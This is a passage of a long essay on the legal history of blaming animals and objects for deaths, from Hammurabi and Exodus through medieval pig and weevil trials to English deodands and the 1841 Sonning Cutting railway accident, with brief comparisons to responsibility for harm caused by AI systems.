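# Deodands, animal trials and the blaming of AI systems

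## What it means to hold a thing, an animal or an owner liable

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it and sometimes by undergoing punishment. Courts today place that duty on human beings and on bodies such as companies, but for centuries European courts also tried and executed animals that had killed people. Until 1846, English law took the animal or object that had caused a person's death, known as a deodand, and in practice the owner paid its value. Now that software drives cars and gives advice, some people blame it for harm, and others have proposed to make it a defendant. All of these cases raise the question of whether blaming the thing that did harm shields the person who owns or runs it, or makes that person answer for the harm.

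### A dog bite in New York

In New York State, a dog bit Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, as she was delivering a package to the home of its owners, Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow. Flanders sued the Goodfellows for strict liability and negligence (Judge Halligan, *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, 2025).

Negligence is failing to take the care that a situation calls for. An owner who opens the front door and lets an excited dog run at a stranger may be negligent even if the dog has never bitten anyone. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. In New York, pet owners are strictly liable only if they knew or should have known that the animal was vicious, as the law firm WSHB explains in *Court Tightens the Leash on Defendants*. Once the victim proves this, precautions are no defence, so an owner who built a high fence is still liable if the dog got over it.

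The lower courts dismissed both of Flanders's claims, according to Insurance Journal's *New York High Court Unleashes Expanded Liability for Pet Owners* (2025). They found too little evidence that the Goodfellows knew or should have known that the dog was vicious, and a 2006 precedent, *Bard v. Jahnke*, barred negligence claims over domestic animals. For nearly twenty years, then, New Yorkers bitten by a careless neighbour's dog could not recover their losses unless the neighbour had reason to know that the dog was vicious. In April 2025 the state's highest court reinstated both claims and overruled *Bard*'s bar on negligence claims, as Russell and Mann describe in *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability for Domestic Animal Attacks* (2025). The ruling let Flanders take both claims to trial but did not decide whether the Goodfellows were liable.

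Suppose now that the Goodfellows had hired a dog-walking company, and that its employee had carelessly dropped the leash. The company would owe Flanders money for the employee's carelessness. This is vicarious liability, a duty to pay for harm that someone else did, and lawyers have never quite agreed on the reason for it. Oliver Wendell Holmes (1881), in *Early Forms of Liability*, the opening lecture of *The Common Law*, gives the example of a baker whose driver runs somebody down while delivering rolls. The traditional reason for making the baker pay is that he chose a bad driver. If he can show that he chose with the greatest care, the reason given is instead that somebody who can afford the damages ought to pay them.

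A dog cannot be sued because it is property, not a legal person. A legal person is any being or body, such as a human or a company, that can own property, sue and be sued. *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals* (Girgen, 2003) describes how this distinction affected a New Jersey case in the 1990s. A judge had ordered the death of Taro, an Akita that had allegedly bitten a ten-year-old girl, and Taro spent more than a thousand days in custody during the appeals. The governor, Christine Todd Whitman, wanted to spare him but could not issue a pardon, because only a person can receive one, so she cancelled his forfeiture as property instead.

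Legal personhood does not guarantee that a victim gets any money. A defendant, whether a person or a company, is judgment-proof if it has too little money or property to pay what a court awards.

### What liability is for

People want at least four things from liability. Compensation moves the loss from the victim to someone else, so it depends on finding a defendant who can pay. Deterrence gives people a reason to be careful, but it works only on someone who can foresee the penalty and act differently. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, so it requires a wrongdoer. A public account establishes what happened and who or what caused it, and an inquest can provide one without anyone having to pay.

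A single measure often achieves some of these without the others. If the Goodfellows' insurer paid Flanders, she would be compensated, but the owners would feel little beyond a higher premium. Killing the dog would prevent another bite and might satisfy somebody's anger, but it would not cover the medical bills.

### The ox that gored

Some of the oldest surviving rules about liability concern an ox that kills a person. Laws 250 to 252 of the Babylonian king Hammurabi's code deal with this, and Exodus 21:28–32 covers nearly the same cases. The Ancient History Sourcebook's *Code of Hammurabi, c. 1780 BCE* dates his reign to 1795–1750 BC. A Babylonian mina was 60 shekels of silver, so the half mina and third of a mina in the code equal 30 and 20 shekels.

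| What happened | Hammurabi 250–252 | Exodus 21:28–32 |
|---|---|---|
| An ox with no known history kills a free person | The family has no claim | The community stones the ox and nobody may eat it; the owner goes free |
| The owner had a warning, did nothing, and the ox kills a free person | The owner pays 30 shekels | The community stones the ox; the owner dies too, or pays whatever ransom is set |
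| The ox kills a slave (the text implies a warning) | The owner pays 20 shekels | The community stones the ox; the owner pays the slave's master 30 shekels |

Before any warning, the victim's family gets nothing under either the Babylonian rules or Exodus, though in Exodus the owner loses the ox, including its meat. After a warning, the owner is personally liable, and in Exodus he may be put to death. This is much like New York's condition for strict liability, that the owner knew or should have known of the danger, but the ancient rules also require that the owner failed to tie up the ox or keep it in, which brings them closer to negligence. A Babylonian owner could apparently defend himself by showing that he had tied up the ox, a defence that is not available under strict liability in New York.

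In *The Goring Ox Again*, Jackson (1974) concludes that the rule of stoning a goring ox began as self-protection, and that a semi-nomadic group may have been content to drive the animal off into the desert. In the older biblical stories, crowds stone a danger they would rather not touch. One old reading is that the Israelites thought the ox a murderer, but Jackson points out that they did not execute murderers by stoning. A dead man's kinsman hunted the killer down and struck him on the spot, presumably with a sword. On Jackson's view, the earliest stoning had little to do with guilt, and people interpreted it as a punishment only later.

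### Rome: pay for the harm or hand over the slave

Under the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of 451 BC, the owner of an animal that had done damage had to either pay for the damage or surrender the animal. The same rule, which lawyers call noxal surrender, covered slaves and children.

Suppose a slave worth 1,000 coins burns down a barn worth 5,000. Under noxal surrender, the slave's owner can pay the 5,000 or hand over the slave. The owner hands over the slave, which leaves the barn's owner 4,000 short. If the slave breaks a cart worth 300, the slave's owner pays the 300 and keeps the slave. The slave's owner cannot avoid liability by blaming the slave, but never loses more than the damage or the slave's value, whichever is smaller. The victim bears any damage above the slave's value.

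Later Roman law raised the limit on an owner's liability where the owner was at fault. A master became personally liable for certain wrongs by a slave if he had known of them, and the owner of an overloaded mule became personally liable if it threw its pack onto a passer-by. Shipowners and innkeepers then became liable for the wrongs of the people they employed, including free people who could themselves be sued. Holmes traces the whole modern doctrine of employers' liability to that step. South African courts still hear the Roman action for damage by animals, but the owner can no longer surrender the animal instead of paying, so an owner who did nothing wrong now pays in full.

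### Athens: a court for stones and axes

The Athenians tried objects in a court that sat in the Prytaneum, the public hall. According to Girgen, it heard cases of killing by a person whom nobody could identify or find, by a lifeless thing such as a falling stone, and by an animal. There is decent evidence for the trials of objects. The orator Aeschines mentioned in passing, as something every listener knew, that Athenians banished "stocks and stones and steel" that had killed a man, and the traveller Pausanias noted with some surprise in the second century AD that the court still sat. The evidence for animal trials is thin, since Aristotle is the only classical writer who refers to them explicitly and no direct evidence of an actual one survives.

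In his *Laws* (873 to 874), Plato sets out how an imaginary city should deal with animals and objects that kill people. If an animal kills someone, the victim's relatives prosecute it for homicide, unless it did so while competing in the public games. If it is convicted, they kill it and throw the body outside the frontier. If a lifeless thing other than lightning kills someone, the nearest relative appoints a neighbour as judge, and the thing is also thrown outside the frontier.

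Nobody received any money from this, and the owner lost an animal or a roof beam. The usual explanation is religious. A killing was thought to pollute the city, and an unavenged spirit might bring plague or drought, so the citizens needed somebody or something to expel. Of the four purposes, a public account fits best, because a person had died, perhaps with no known culprit, and the court made a finding about the cause and acted on it.

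### Vengeance, or an upset in the order of things

Holmes argued that liability for harm done by one's property began as vengeance on the property itself, and that compensation came later, when owners started paying to avert the vengeance. He took the ox, the Roman slave and the Athenian axe as evidence.

The Roman jurist Gaius had explained surrender as a matter of fairness, since an owner should not lose more than the slave because of the slave's wrong. Holmes thought this had the history backwards, and the details of the Roman rule give him some support. The victim sued whoever owned the slave or animal on the day of the lawsuit, even if somebody else had been in charge of it on the day of the harm, which would make no sense if the law were aimed at careless owners. If a wild animal escaped, its owner's liability ended because the ownership had ended. One damaged passage of Gaius even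 seems to let an owner avoid liability by handing over the offender's corpse. Holmes called the owner's liability "merely a way of getting at the slave or animal". If he was right, the limit on the owner's loss was left over from a procedure aimed at the slave or animal, and was not designed to protect owners. Holmes thought it typical of law that a rule survives the belief that produced it and later generations find a respectable new reason for it.

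Jacob Finkelstein, a scholar of ancient Mesopotamia, rejected the idea that early peoples in general had punished animals and things. In a 1973 article and in *The Ox That Gored* (1981), he argued that people put animals on trial and execute them only where they have adopted the Bible's ranking of creation, which places humans above animals. In his view, an ox that kills a person has violated this ranking, whatever it intended, and the community destroys the ox to restore it. Killing a person made the ox "an object of public horror", he wrote in a passage quoted on the website Talmudology.

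Hammurabi's laws are probably Finkelstein's best evidence. If revenge on the animal were the universal starting point, one would expect to find it in Babylon, but the code has no penalty for the ox. Finkelstein also warned, as quoted in smithblawg's *Deodand* (2013), that hardly any evidence of Anglo-Saxon practice is safely free of biblical influence. This is a problem for Holmes, who relied on the laws of King Alfred, because Alfred's law book opens with a long translation from Exodus. But Holmes also had the Salic Law of the Franks, which he judged too early for Roman or biblical influence. Under that law, the owner of an animal that killed someone paid half the blood money and gave up the animal for the other half.

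The historian Esther Cohen had a good reply to Finkelstein, which Girgen endorses. She argued that he found no animal trials elsewhere because he was looking for European courtrooms. Among the Kuki of South Asia, when a tiger killed someone, the victim's family lived in disgrace until they had killed and eaten that tiger or another one. There was no judge, but the practice looks very much like revenge on an animal, and it owed nothing to Genesis.

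Holmes seems right that the passion is widespread. Whether the law of liability grew out of it is less clear, and one of his own examples suggests it did not. Under Alfred's law, if a tree fell and killed a man during shared work, his relatives could have the tree if they removed it from the land within thirty nights. The Kuki, by Holmes's account, chopped such a tree to chips. Letting the relatives take the tree away suggests that they wanted the timber rather than revenge. The legal historian Geoffrey MacCormack has similarly argued that early law gave a killer animal to the victim's family to compensate them.

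### When nobody could have known

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this old difficulty its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we ordinarily hold people responsible for a machine when they can know what it will do and can control it. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and it may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to blame either of them.

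The ox with no known history is much the same case, because it acted by itself and its owner had no warning. Hammurabi left the loss with the victim's family, the Israelites destroyed the ox, and the Romans made the owner pay up to the animal's value. None of these rules required proof that the owner could have predicted the harm. Matthias meant his conclusion to cover legal liability as well as moral blame, but it looks too strong for the law, because strict liability has never depended on prediction. His argument is stronger against retribution, which requires someone who deserves punishment.

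"Operator" is also ambiguous. Suppose a hospital uses software to monitor patients' heart rhythms. The developer is the company that built the software. The deployer is the hospital, which decides what the software may do, including whether an alarm goes to a nurse or straight to a doctor. The front-line operator is the nurse at the screen when a patient's heart stops. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when a carmaker runs its own taxis. A journalist could call either the hospital or the nurse "the operator", but the hospital decided how many screens the nurse had to watch.

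## Animal trials: the sow of Savigny and the weevils of Saint-Julien

From the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, courts in much of continental Europe put animals on trial. If a pig or a bull killed somebody, a secular court tried the animal and usually hanged it. If insects or rodents were eating the crops, the villagers complained to a church court, which could order the whole swarm to leave and curse it if it stayed. *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (Evans, 1906) collects the known cases and prints some of the original records. Two of these records, from Savigny in Burgundy and Saint-Julien in Savoy, are detailed enough to follow step by step, though they do not always match Evans's account.

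### The sow of Savigny

A few days before Christmas, a sow in Savigny killed a five-year-old boy named Jehan Martin. Katherine de Barnault, the lady of Savigny, had the right to administer justice there, and the sow and its six piglets were held in her prison. On 10 January 1457 her judge, a squire named Nicolas Quarroillon, heard the case beside the castle moat.

The defendant in the record is the sow's owner, Jehan Bailly. The lady's prosecutor alleged that the pigs had been present at the killing, that the sow had murdered the boy, and that this had happened through Bailly's fault ("faulte et culpe"). The judge asked Bailly three times whether he could give any reason not to punish the sow. Bailly answered that he had nothing to say for the present. Girgen describes appointed defence lawyers as normal in secular trials, but no lawyer for Bailly or the sow appears in the Savigny record.

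After hearing witnesses and taking advice from lawyers, the judge declared the sow confiscated to the lady and sentenced the animal to hang by the hind feet. The lady's gallows was not standing, so he specified a tree. Étienne Poinceau, an executioner from Chalon-sur-Saône, took the sow on a small cart to an oak and hanged her there.

The piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy. The judge postponed their case and offered them back to Bailly, provided that he paid for their keep and gave security to return them if proof turned up. He also ordered anyone who knew more to come forward or be fined. Bailly refused the offer and disowned the piglets. His reasons are not in the record, but accepting would have meant feeding and guaranteeing six animals that the court might still hang. In February the judge awarded them to the lady as ownerless property.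 Girgen writes that the court pardoned the piglets partly because of their youth and their mother's bad example, but neither reason appears in the record.

Bailly lost a sow and six piglets, and the piglets went to the lady. The record contains no fine on Bailly, despite the accusation of fault, and no payment to the boy's family. Bailly and a Jehan Martin, presumably the boy's father, were both witnesses when the judge gave the piglets away.

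### The weevils of Saint-Julien

Saint-Julien was a wine-growing village on the road over Mont Cenis, and in 1545 small green weevils were eating its vines. The villagers brought a case against them in the bishop's court, where a procurator (who handled the procedure) and an advocate (who wrote the arguments) represented the insects. In May 1546 the judge declined to curse the weevils. He reasoned that God had made plants to feed flying creatures as well as people, and that the villagers' own sins were a better explanation for the damage. These sins included failing to pay tithes, the share of the harvest they owed to the Church. He ordered the villagers to repent, pay their tithes, hold three high masses and walk in procession round the vineyards, with at least two people from every household.

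According to the villagers, this worked. But the weevils came back, and in April 1587 the village's representatives asked the court to reopen the case, inspect the damage and proceed to excommunication. Both of the insects' lawyers had died, so the court appointed a new procurator, Antoine Filliol, for "a moderate fee", and a new advocate, Pierre Rembaud. It also ordered the villagers to repeat the masses and processions of 1546 first. The parish priest certified on 24 May that they had done so. Evans dates this certificate to 1546 and treats it as evidence that the first prayers had succeeded, but it appears among the court's papers for 1587, when the weevils stayed and the case continued.

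In the defence that Filliol handed in on 5 June, Rembaud began with a procedural argument. Excommunication is a penalty for defying a court, and weevils cannot defy a court because nobody can lawfully summon them. He then cited Genesis, where God creates the animals before human beings, tells them to multiply and gives them plants to eat. He argued that weevils live by instinct, under a law of nature older than any human law, and cannot tell which plants people have set aside for themselves. The villagers, he said, would do better to repent, as the people of Nineveh did when Jonah warned them.

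The villagers' advocate, François Fay, replied that being created earlier gave the animals no privilege, because they existed for the sake of humans. He added that the other side had said nothing new since 1546. Rembaud answered in July that even if animals are subject to humans, it does not follow that humans may excommunicate them.

While the lawyers exchanged papers, the villagers tried to settle. On 29 June, after mass, they met in the square, and two-thirds of the inhabitants agreed to offer the weevils a piece of land called La Grand Feisse, with hazels, cherries, oaks and good grass. The villagers would keep the right to cross the land, use its springs, mine ochre there without harming the insects' food, and shelter there in wartime. They were ready to sign a permanent contract, and to add more land elsewhere if the weevils' lawyers found the plot too small.

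The harvest and the Duke of Savoy's troops, who were crossing Mont Cenis, delayed the answer. On 3 September Filliol rejected the offer, saying that the land was barren, and asked for the case to be dismissed with costs. The villagers' lawyer insisted that the land was full of shrubs and small trees. The judge ordered an inspection of the land before he would give a final judgment, but the page breaks off partway through that order because rats or insects have eaten it. There may never have been a final decision, since the surviving text contains only the order for an inspection, though Evans treats the decision as lost with the page. Notes in the margin, dated 20 December 1587, when there can have been few weevils left on the vines, list 22 florins in costs.

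This defence was unusually thorough, but lawyers for vermin generally succeeded with procedural arguments. Bartholomew Chassenée made his name in 1522 by defending the rats of Autun, who had eaten the province's barley. When the rats failed to appear, he argued that they lived scattered over many villages and that a single summons could not have reached them all. The court had a second summons read in every parish where there were rats. When they still did not come, Chassenée said that the journey was long and that they were afraid of the cats along the way. According to *Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013), the court granted a postponement because of the cats. At Stelvio in 1519, the judge ordered the field mice to leave, but gave pregnant and infant mice safe passage and fourteen more days.

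Chassenée took the proceedings seriously and later wrote a treatise defending the Church's power to curse animals. In answer to the objection that animals cannot commit crimes, he argued that a court may restrain someone from doing future harm even where it could not punish that person for past harm. The villagers of Saint-Julien also wanted to prevent further harm. Carlo d'Addosio, an earlier scholar, had classed these cases as civil suits, but Evans objected that nobody in them was suing for damages.

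Seeking damages from the weevils would have been pointless. They were judgment-proof because they had no property, and they had no owner from whom the villagers could have collected. AI agents that nobody owns raise the same difficulty. The villagers lost the grapes, paid the court's fees and offered to give up land, and in 1546 they had also taken the blame.

### Did the owners escape?

The sow had an owner. Evans held that courts generally treated the owner of a killer animal as wholly blameless and sometimes paid him for his loss. The records in his own appendix fit this claim poorly.

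| Place and year | Who died | The order about the animals | What the owner lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Marcel, 1379 | The town swineherd's son | Three sows and one of the local prior's pigs to die | The prior lost one pig; the rest of both herds went free |
| Savigny, 1457 | A boy of five | Sow hanged, piglets confiscated | All seven pigs |
| Clermont, 1494 | A baby | Pig hanged | The court named no owner |
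| Josaphat, 1499 | A girl of about eighteen months | Pig hanged | The pig and a fine of 18 francs |
| Beaupré, 1499 | A farm servant of fourteen or fifteen | Bull confiscated and hanged | The bull |
| Senlis, 1567 | A girl of four months | Sow hanged | The sow, with a claim against the owners still open |

At Josaphat the pig's owners, Jehan Delalande and his wife, had been nursing the child who died, on her mother's behalf. The court kept them in prison until they paid the fine or gave good security for it. Evans says they were at fault as guardians, not as owners, which is plausible, but the court gave no reason in its judgment. At Senlis the sow belonged to the dead girl's uncle, who lived next door. The prosecutor had made a claim against him and his wife, but the court had the sow hanged and left that claim for later. None of these records shows a payment to an owner.

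The victims' families received nothing in any of the six cases, even at Beaupré, where the dead boy had been looking after the cattle for the bull's owner. The fine at Josaphat went to the court.

The *Établissements de Saint Louis*, a thirteenth-century collection of French customary law, had a harsher rule for owners. If an owner admitted that he had known of the animal's vice, the court could hang him. If he swore that he had not known, he paid the fine due for a person's death. Either way he lost the animal. Exodus drew a similar distinction for the owner of a goring ox, but here it depended on the owner's own word. Few owners can have confessed, since the rule punished honesty far more than carelessness, though an owner who lied still had to pay the fine.

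Hanging the pig usually limited its owner's loss to the pig. Roman noxal surrender had a similar effect, but it gave the animal to the victim, whereas at Savigny the lady got the piglets and nobody got the sow. In at least one case the owner was also the judge. At Saint-Marcel the prior held the right of justice over the town, and his pigs were among the animals that his steward arrested. He asked the Duke of Burgundy to let most of them go, and the duke agreed.

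The courts could compensate an owner they thought innocent. German jurists of the seventeenth century held that when a man was executed for having sex with somebody else's animal, and the animal was killed too, his estate should pay its owner, or the public treasury should if he left nothing. Nobody offered Bailly compensation, which suggests that people thought the owner of a killer pig should bear some of the cost.

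### Why hang a pig?

Philippe de Beaumanoir, a French royal official, wrote in 1283 that courts should not punish animals, because a crime requires intent and animals do not know good from evil. Roman law had already held that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. People now make the same argument against punishing AI systems.

Courts hanged pigs for centuries, and their judgments seldom mention intent. The judge at Savigny wanted to know whether the piglets had eaten any of the boy, but did not ask if they had meant to. The best exception is a 1750 case at Vanvres, where a court condemned a man to death for having sex with a donkey but acquitted the donkey because she had not taken part of her own free will. The local prior and other residents had signed a certificate saying that she was "a most honest creature" and that they had known her for four years.

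Perhaps a pig's execution could teach people, if not the pig. A jurist quoted by the historian Paul Friedland thought that the sight of a hanged pig taught parents and nurses not to leave children alone, and owners to lock up their animals. Children needed the protection because pigs wandered freely through streets and farmyards. Riders were at risk too. In 1131 the heir to the French throne died when a boar ran between his horse's legs in Paris.

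Some of the records support this explanation. The court at Clermont hanged its pig as an example. The baby's mother had left him with his nine-year-old sister, who went out to play. The Senlis court forbade everyone in its territory to let such animals loose without a guard, and threatened fines and corporal punishment. But the ban and the fines were the main deterrent, and the hanging added little. Bailly would have lost just as much if the lady had confiscated the sow and eaten her. Hanging did make the loss public, and it may have frightened some neighbours, but it was an expensive way to warn them. Executing a sow at Meulan in 1403 cost more than 69 sous, of which 54 went to an executioner who had come from Paris.

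Friedland and the historian Esther Cohen instead explain the trials in terms of public order. A violent death had upset the community, and a solemn trial and execution showed everyone that justice, human and divine, was still in force. I think the pig trials support this explanation best, because the participants cared so much about proper procedure. At Schweinfurt in 1576, a sow tore a child's hand and bit off an ear, and the hangman took the sow from custody and hanged her without waiting for a judgment. The town was outraged, evidently because he had acted as judge, and he had to flee.

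The form also mattered to whoever owned the court. In 1572 officers of the abbot of Moyen-Montier handed a condemned pig to the executioner on a rope. By custom the abbot delivered human criminals naked, and the officers recorded that the rope did not affect his right to keep doing so. At Savigny the prosecutor asked for certified copies of the sentence, of Bailly's refusal of the piglets, of the hanging and of the final award. The lady who owned the court had no gallows standing, so she had good reason to want written proof that her court could put a killer to death.

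The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argues in The Public Domain Review's *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law* that the trials made sense of senseless events. In his view, treating an accident as a crime gave it a culprit and a known procedure, which made the world feel less arbitrary. That may describe how the parents at Savigny felt, but a pig killing a child was no mystery in a village full of loose pigs, and the prosecutor already had a human explanation in Bailly's fault. The idea suits Saint-Julien better, where nobody knew why the weevils had come and the court gave sin as the reason.

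### Curses and tithes

Leeson, an economist, argues that vermin trials helped the Church collect tithes. His explanation doesn't cover the pig trials. Tithes typically took about a tenth of the crop and, by one estimate, supplied two-thirds of the Church's revenue on the eve of the French Revolution. Farmers could easily evade them by hiding part of the harvest, planting new plots without declaring them, or switching to crops that carried a lower rate. The Church could threaten evaders with excommunication and damnation, but this only deterred people who believed in those penalties. In Leeson's account, vermin trials strengthened that belief. If the weevils left after the Church cursed them, villagers would conclude that the curse had worked and be more careful to pay their tithes.

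But insects also leave on their own, and they are more likely to do so during a longer trial. Suppose a villager thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Church's curses are real, and will pay his full tithe only if that rises to 50 per cent. Suppose also that a real curse always works, but that if the curse is empty, the insects still have a 20 per cent chance of leaving within a week and an 80 per cent chance of leaving within three months.

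If the insects leave within a week, the villager's belief rises to 68 per cent, which is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). He will then pay, but the chance of the insects leaving that soon is only 44 per cent. A three-month trial has an 86 per cent chance of success, but success raises his belief only to 35 per cent, and he keeps his money. The court's best choice is a trial of intermediate length, the longest one after which success still raises his belief to 50 per cent. With these invented numbers, that trial succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Leeson argues that church courts chose the length of their trials with this trade-off in mind.

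The records of Saint-Julien do support the link with tithes. The order of 1546 blamed the plague partly on unpaid tithes, and the court sent the same text back to the parish in 1587. A court at Troyes that threatened insects in 1516 also urged the people to pay their tithes promptly and honestly. But these courts used a more direct method than the theory describes. They told farmers that God had sent the insects because of their sins, including the failure to pay tithes. A farmer who believed that had a reason to pay whether or not curses worked on weevils.

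The length of the case fits less well. It ran from April to December, long enough for the weevils' season to end, so their departure would have proved very little. The length does not seem deliberate, since the delays came from holidays, the harvest, passing soldiers and lawyers who wanted more time. The surviving record also contains no curse.

The Church could also credit the curse if the insects left and blame the people's sins if they stayed, which Girgen calls a no-lose situation. But the villagers in Leeson's model are rational, and if a real curse often fails because of sin, they should treat the insects' leaving as weaker evidence that the curse was real. The theory works best as an explanation of why church courts were willing to hear these cases. The villagers' own motive needs less explaining, since they were losing their wine and had no pesticide that worked. Manuals of the time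 recommended weasel ashes, or water in which somebody had washed a cat, and advised farmers to turn to the Church when all else failed.

### How good is the evidence?

Nearly everyone who writes about animal trials starts from Evans's list of more than 191 prosecutions and excommunications, which date from the ninth century to the twentieth. The list omits some cases and includes others that do not belong on it.

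The list of known animal trials is too short because many records have been lost. Some courts kept poor records, and in bestiality cases they sometimes burned the papers with the culprits to erase the memory of the crime. In a 2002 survey, the historian Peter Dinzelbacher found trials in many regions, above all in France, but also in Switzerland, the Tyrol, Germany, the Netherlands and the southern Slav lands, with a few in Italy and Spain. It is unclear whether France tried more animals or kept more of its records.

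Some of the recorded animal trials may not have been trials. The case usually given as the first is that of a pig that had eaten a child at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris, in 1266. According to Evans, the pig was convicted and the monks of Sainte-Geneviève had it burned, and Girgen counts this as the oldest confirmed secular trial in western Europe. Frank (2021), in *The pig that was not convicted of homicide*, went back to the two surviving accounts. Both are about a sentence long, and one gives the year as 1268. In both, the abbey's steward burns the pig "en la cour", which here means in the courtyard, not in court. Neither mentions a charge, a hearing or a verdict. Frank thinks the pig was most likely burned so that nobody would eat it, because eating human flesh had made it unclean. He cannot rule out an unrecorded trial, but there is no evidence of one.

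The most famous case, at Falaise in Normandy, is almost as poorly documented. The only confirmed record is a receipt from 1386, in which the hangman acknowledges ten sous and ten deniers for executing a sow that had killed a child, and another ten sous for a new glove. The court is also said to have had the sow maimed in the head and forelegs, to match the child's wounds, and sent to the gallows in human clothes, but these details depend on later retellings and on a church fresco that was whitewashed over in 1820.

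Other cases have also gained details in retelling. In Evans's version of the Saint-Marcel case, a court condemned both herds as accomplices because their cries had shown that they approved of the attack. Girgen repeats this as an example of a court finding malice in animals. The story is based on the duke's letter, in which one pig cries out, three sows attack the boy, and the prior's steward locks up all the pigs present. The letter mentions no approving cries and no sentence on the herds.

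Leeson likewise quotes at length from a speech in a lawsuit that the people of Lombardy supposedly brought against locusts in 1541. The speech comes from a 1668 treatise by Gaspard Bailly, a lawyer in Savoy, who wrote it as a model for other lawyers. The petitioners and their village are both called "N.", and the accused are mice, moles, grasshoppers "and other animals". The speech is good evidence of how a lawyer thought such a case should go, but it is not evidence that this one took place.

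The Savigny and Saint-Julien trials remain credible because their names, dates and adjournments are too specific and mundane for a legend. But a count of animal trials is worth little until someone has checked each case. Frank reports that Eva Schumann checked a number of early modern German cases and that they did not hold up well.

Later historians have found no confirmed animal trial in England. In 1861, a German law journal reported that a jury in Leeds had sentenced a fighting cock to death for killing a small child and had attended the execution. The jury was apparently holding an inquest into the child's death. In 1590, a brewer's man drowned after a horse threw him into the Thames. The coroner's jury did not try the horse but valued it at five shillings for the Queen.

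## Deodands: the Great Western Railway train of 1841

The horse that drowned the brewer's man in 1590 was a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". After a sudden death in England, the local coroner called a jury to find out how the person had died. If the jury decided that an animal or object had caused the death, it named the animal or object and put a price on it. The owner normally paid that price and kept it. If he could not pay, his township had to.

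The money belonged to the Crown, and the king's almoner was supposed to spend it on charity. Over the centuries the Crown granted the right to deodands in many places to bishops, lords of manors and towns. The dead person's family had no right to the money.

### The price of a cart

Lord Campbell, a lawyer who wanted to abolish deodands, explained the rules to the House of Lords in February 1845, in a speech in Hansard, the parliamentary record. If a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a parked wagon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the owner forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. The Lord Chancellor had found an odder case in a law digest. If a cart overturned and threw a man under a passing hay wagon, the owners forfeited both vehicles, both teams of horses and the hay. Things fixed to land, such as the door of a house, were exempt, as were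 ships at sea, but not ships on rivers.

Under a special rule for children, there was no deodand if a child under fourteen fell from a stationary cart, but a moving cart that ran over a child was forfeit as usual. Kirton-Darling reports in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* that the legal historian Anna Pervukhin argued in a 2005 article that this rule was an accident. The jurist Staunford seems to have inferred it from coroners' records, without any firm authority. Pervukhin explains the pattern in the records by arguing that most of these children died at home and jurors did not want to punish grieving parents.

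Pervukhin argues more broadly that juries made the law of deodands, and that lawyers later tried to find principles in the verdicts. The medieval verdicts described in Butler's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) fit this account well. When a mill killed a man in Buckinghamshire in 1377, the jury named only the moving part, which it valued at three shillings, and the miller kept his mill. In 1386, a ten-year-old boy had a seizure on board a ship in the port of Boston and fell on to some rocks. The jury blamed the rocks, which it valued at fourpence. At Billingsgate in 1378, a manure heap collapsed under a man who was untying a boat, and he drowned. The jury blamed the bottom of the heap, which was not worth taking.

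Juries could also be hard on owners. In 1336 a drunken sailor slipped while climbing down a rope from a mast, and the jury valued the rope at ten shillings, enough to buy a decent cow. Butler wonders whether the jurors were punishing the shipmaster for failing to supervise his men. In Bedford in 1272, a workman climbed into a church belfry after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury named as deodand the ladder he had used to get in, although he was no longer on it when he fell. Kirton-Darling reads this as a possible safety penalty on the local prior, whom the court fined for taking the ladder without a warrant. But the court may have fined him only because the ladder now belonged to the king.

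Officials could profit from declaring something a deodand. In 1313 a French merchant's servant drowned in a river near Ely with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt, and the bishop's men declared the money a deodand and gave it to the bishop. Butler calls this an abuse because she finds it hard to imagine that the coins were heavy enough to stop him swimming. A reader of her article replied that £50 in silver weighed about fifty pounds, so the bishop's claim may have been justified.

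In 1377 the House of Commons asked the king to stop taking ships as deodands, because the losses were ruining shipowners and shrinking the fleet. He answered that he would consider individual pleas but keep the right to take ships. The Commons tried again in 1381, and in 1399 they said that nobody dared to build flat-bottomed boats for the Thames any more, which had made food in London more expensive.

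### From a shilling to £2,000

Teresa Sutton's *The deodand and responsibility for death* (1997) reports extensive and valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, and others in Marlborough and Westminster. This complicates the usual history, in which deodands peaked in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, faded away and came back with the railways. Pervukhin also suspects that juries never stopped naming deodands and that officials had merely lost interest in them. If they are right, "revival" is a misleading word for what happened around 1840, because juries were already naming deodands and only the size of the awards changed.

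In the 1830s many deodands were for token sums. In October 1837 a two-ton log killed Terence McGrady at the canal basin in Carlisle, leaving his widow and three young children nearly destitute. Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020) describes how the jury set a nominal deodand and then joined the coroner in raising money for Mrs McGrady. They evidently did not expect the deodand to reach her.

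The first recorded railway deodand, in 1833, was also small. A train of three wagons of sand killed a girl named Jane Hazell, and the jury put £2 on one wagon and its sand. A law magazine noted in 1841 that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, £800 and finally £2,000. Some juries openly used deodands to express disapproval. In 1840 a man died after losing control of a steam carriage in a London street, and The Spectator reported that the jury set a £10 deodand to show that it objected to such vehicles on common roads.

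The railway companies objected to deodands. The Spectator reported that after an accident on the Eastern Counties line the same year, a juror said he had heard that the company did not intend to pay a shilling. He hoped it could be made to pay.

### Christmas Eve in Sonning Cutting

Early on 24 December 1841, a Great Western Railway goods train from London to Bristol entered the cutting at Sonning, near Reading. Three third-class carriages followed the engine, *Hecla*, and its tender, with the heavy goods wagons behind them. The Spectator reported that there were thirty-seven passengers, most of them stonemasons, and that the wagons were carrying oysters and other goods for Christmas.

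Rain had soaked the sides of the cutting, and earth had slipped on to the line. The engine ran into it and came off the rails, and the wagons crushed the carriages from behind. Eight passengers died at the scene and a ninth later. Sixteen others had severe injuries, but the driver and the fireman were unhurt.

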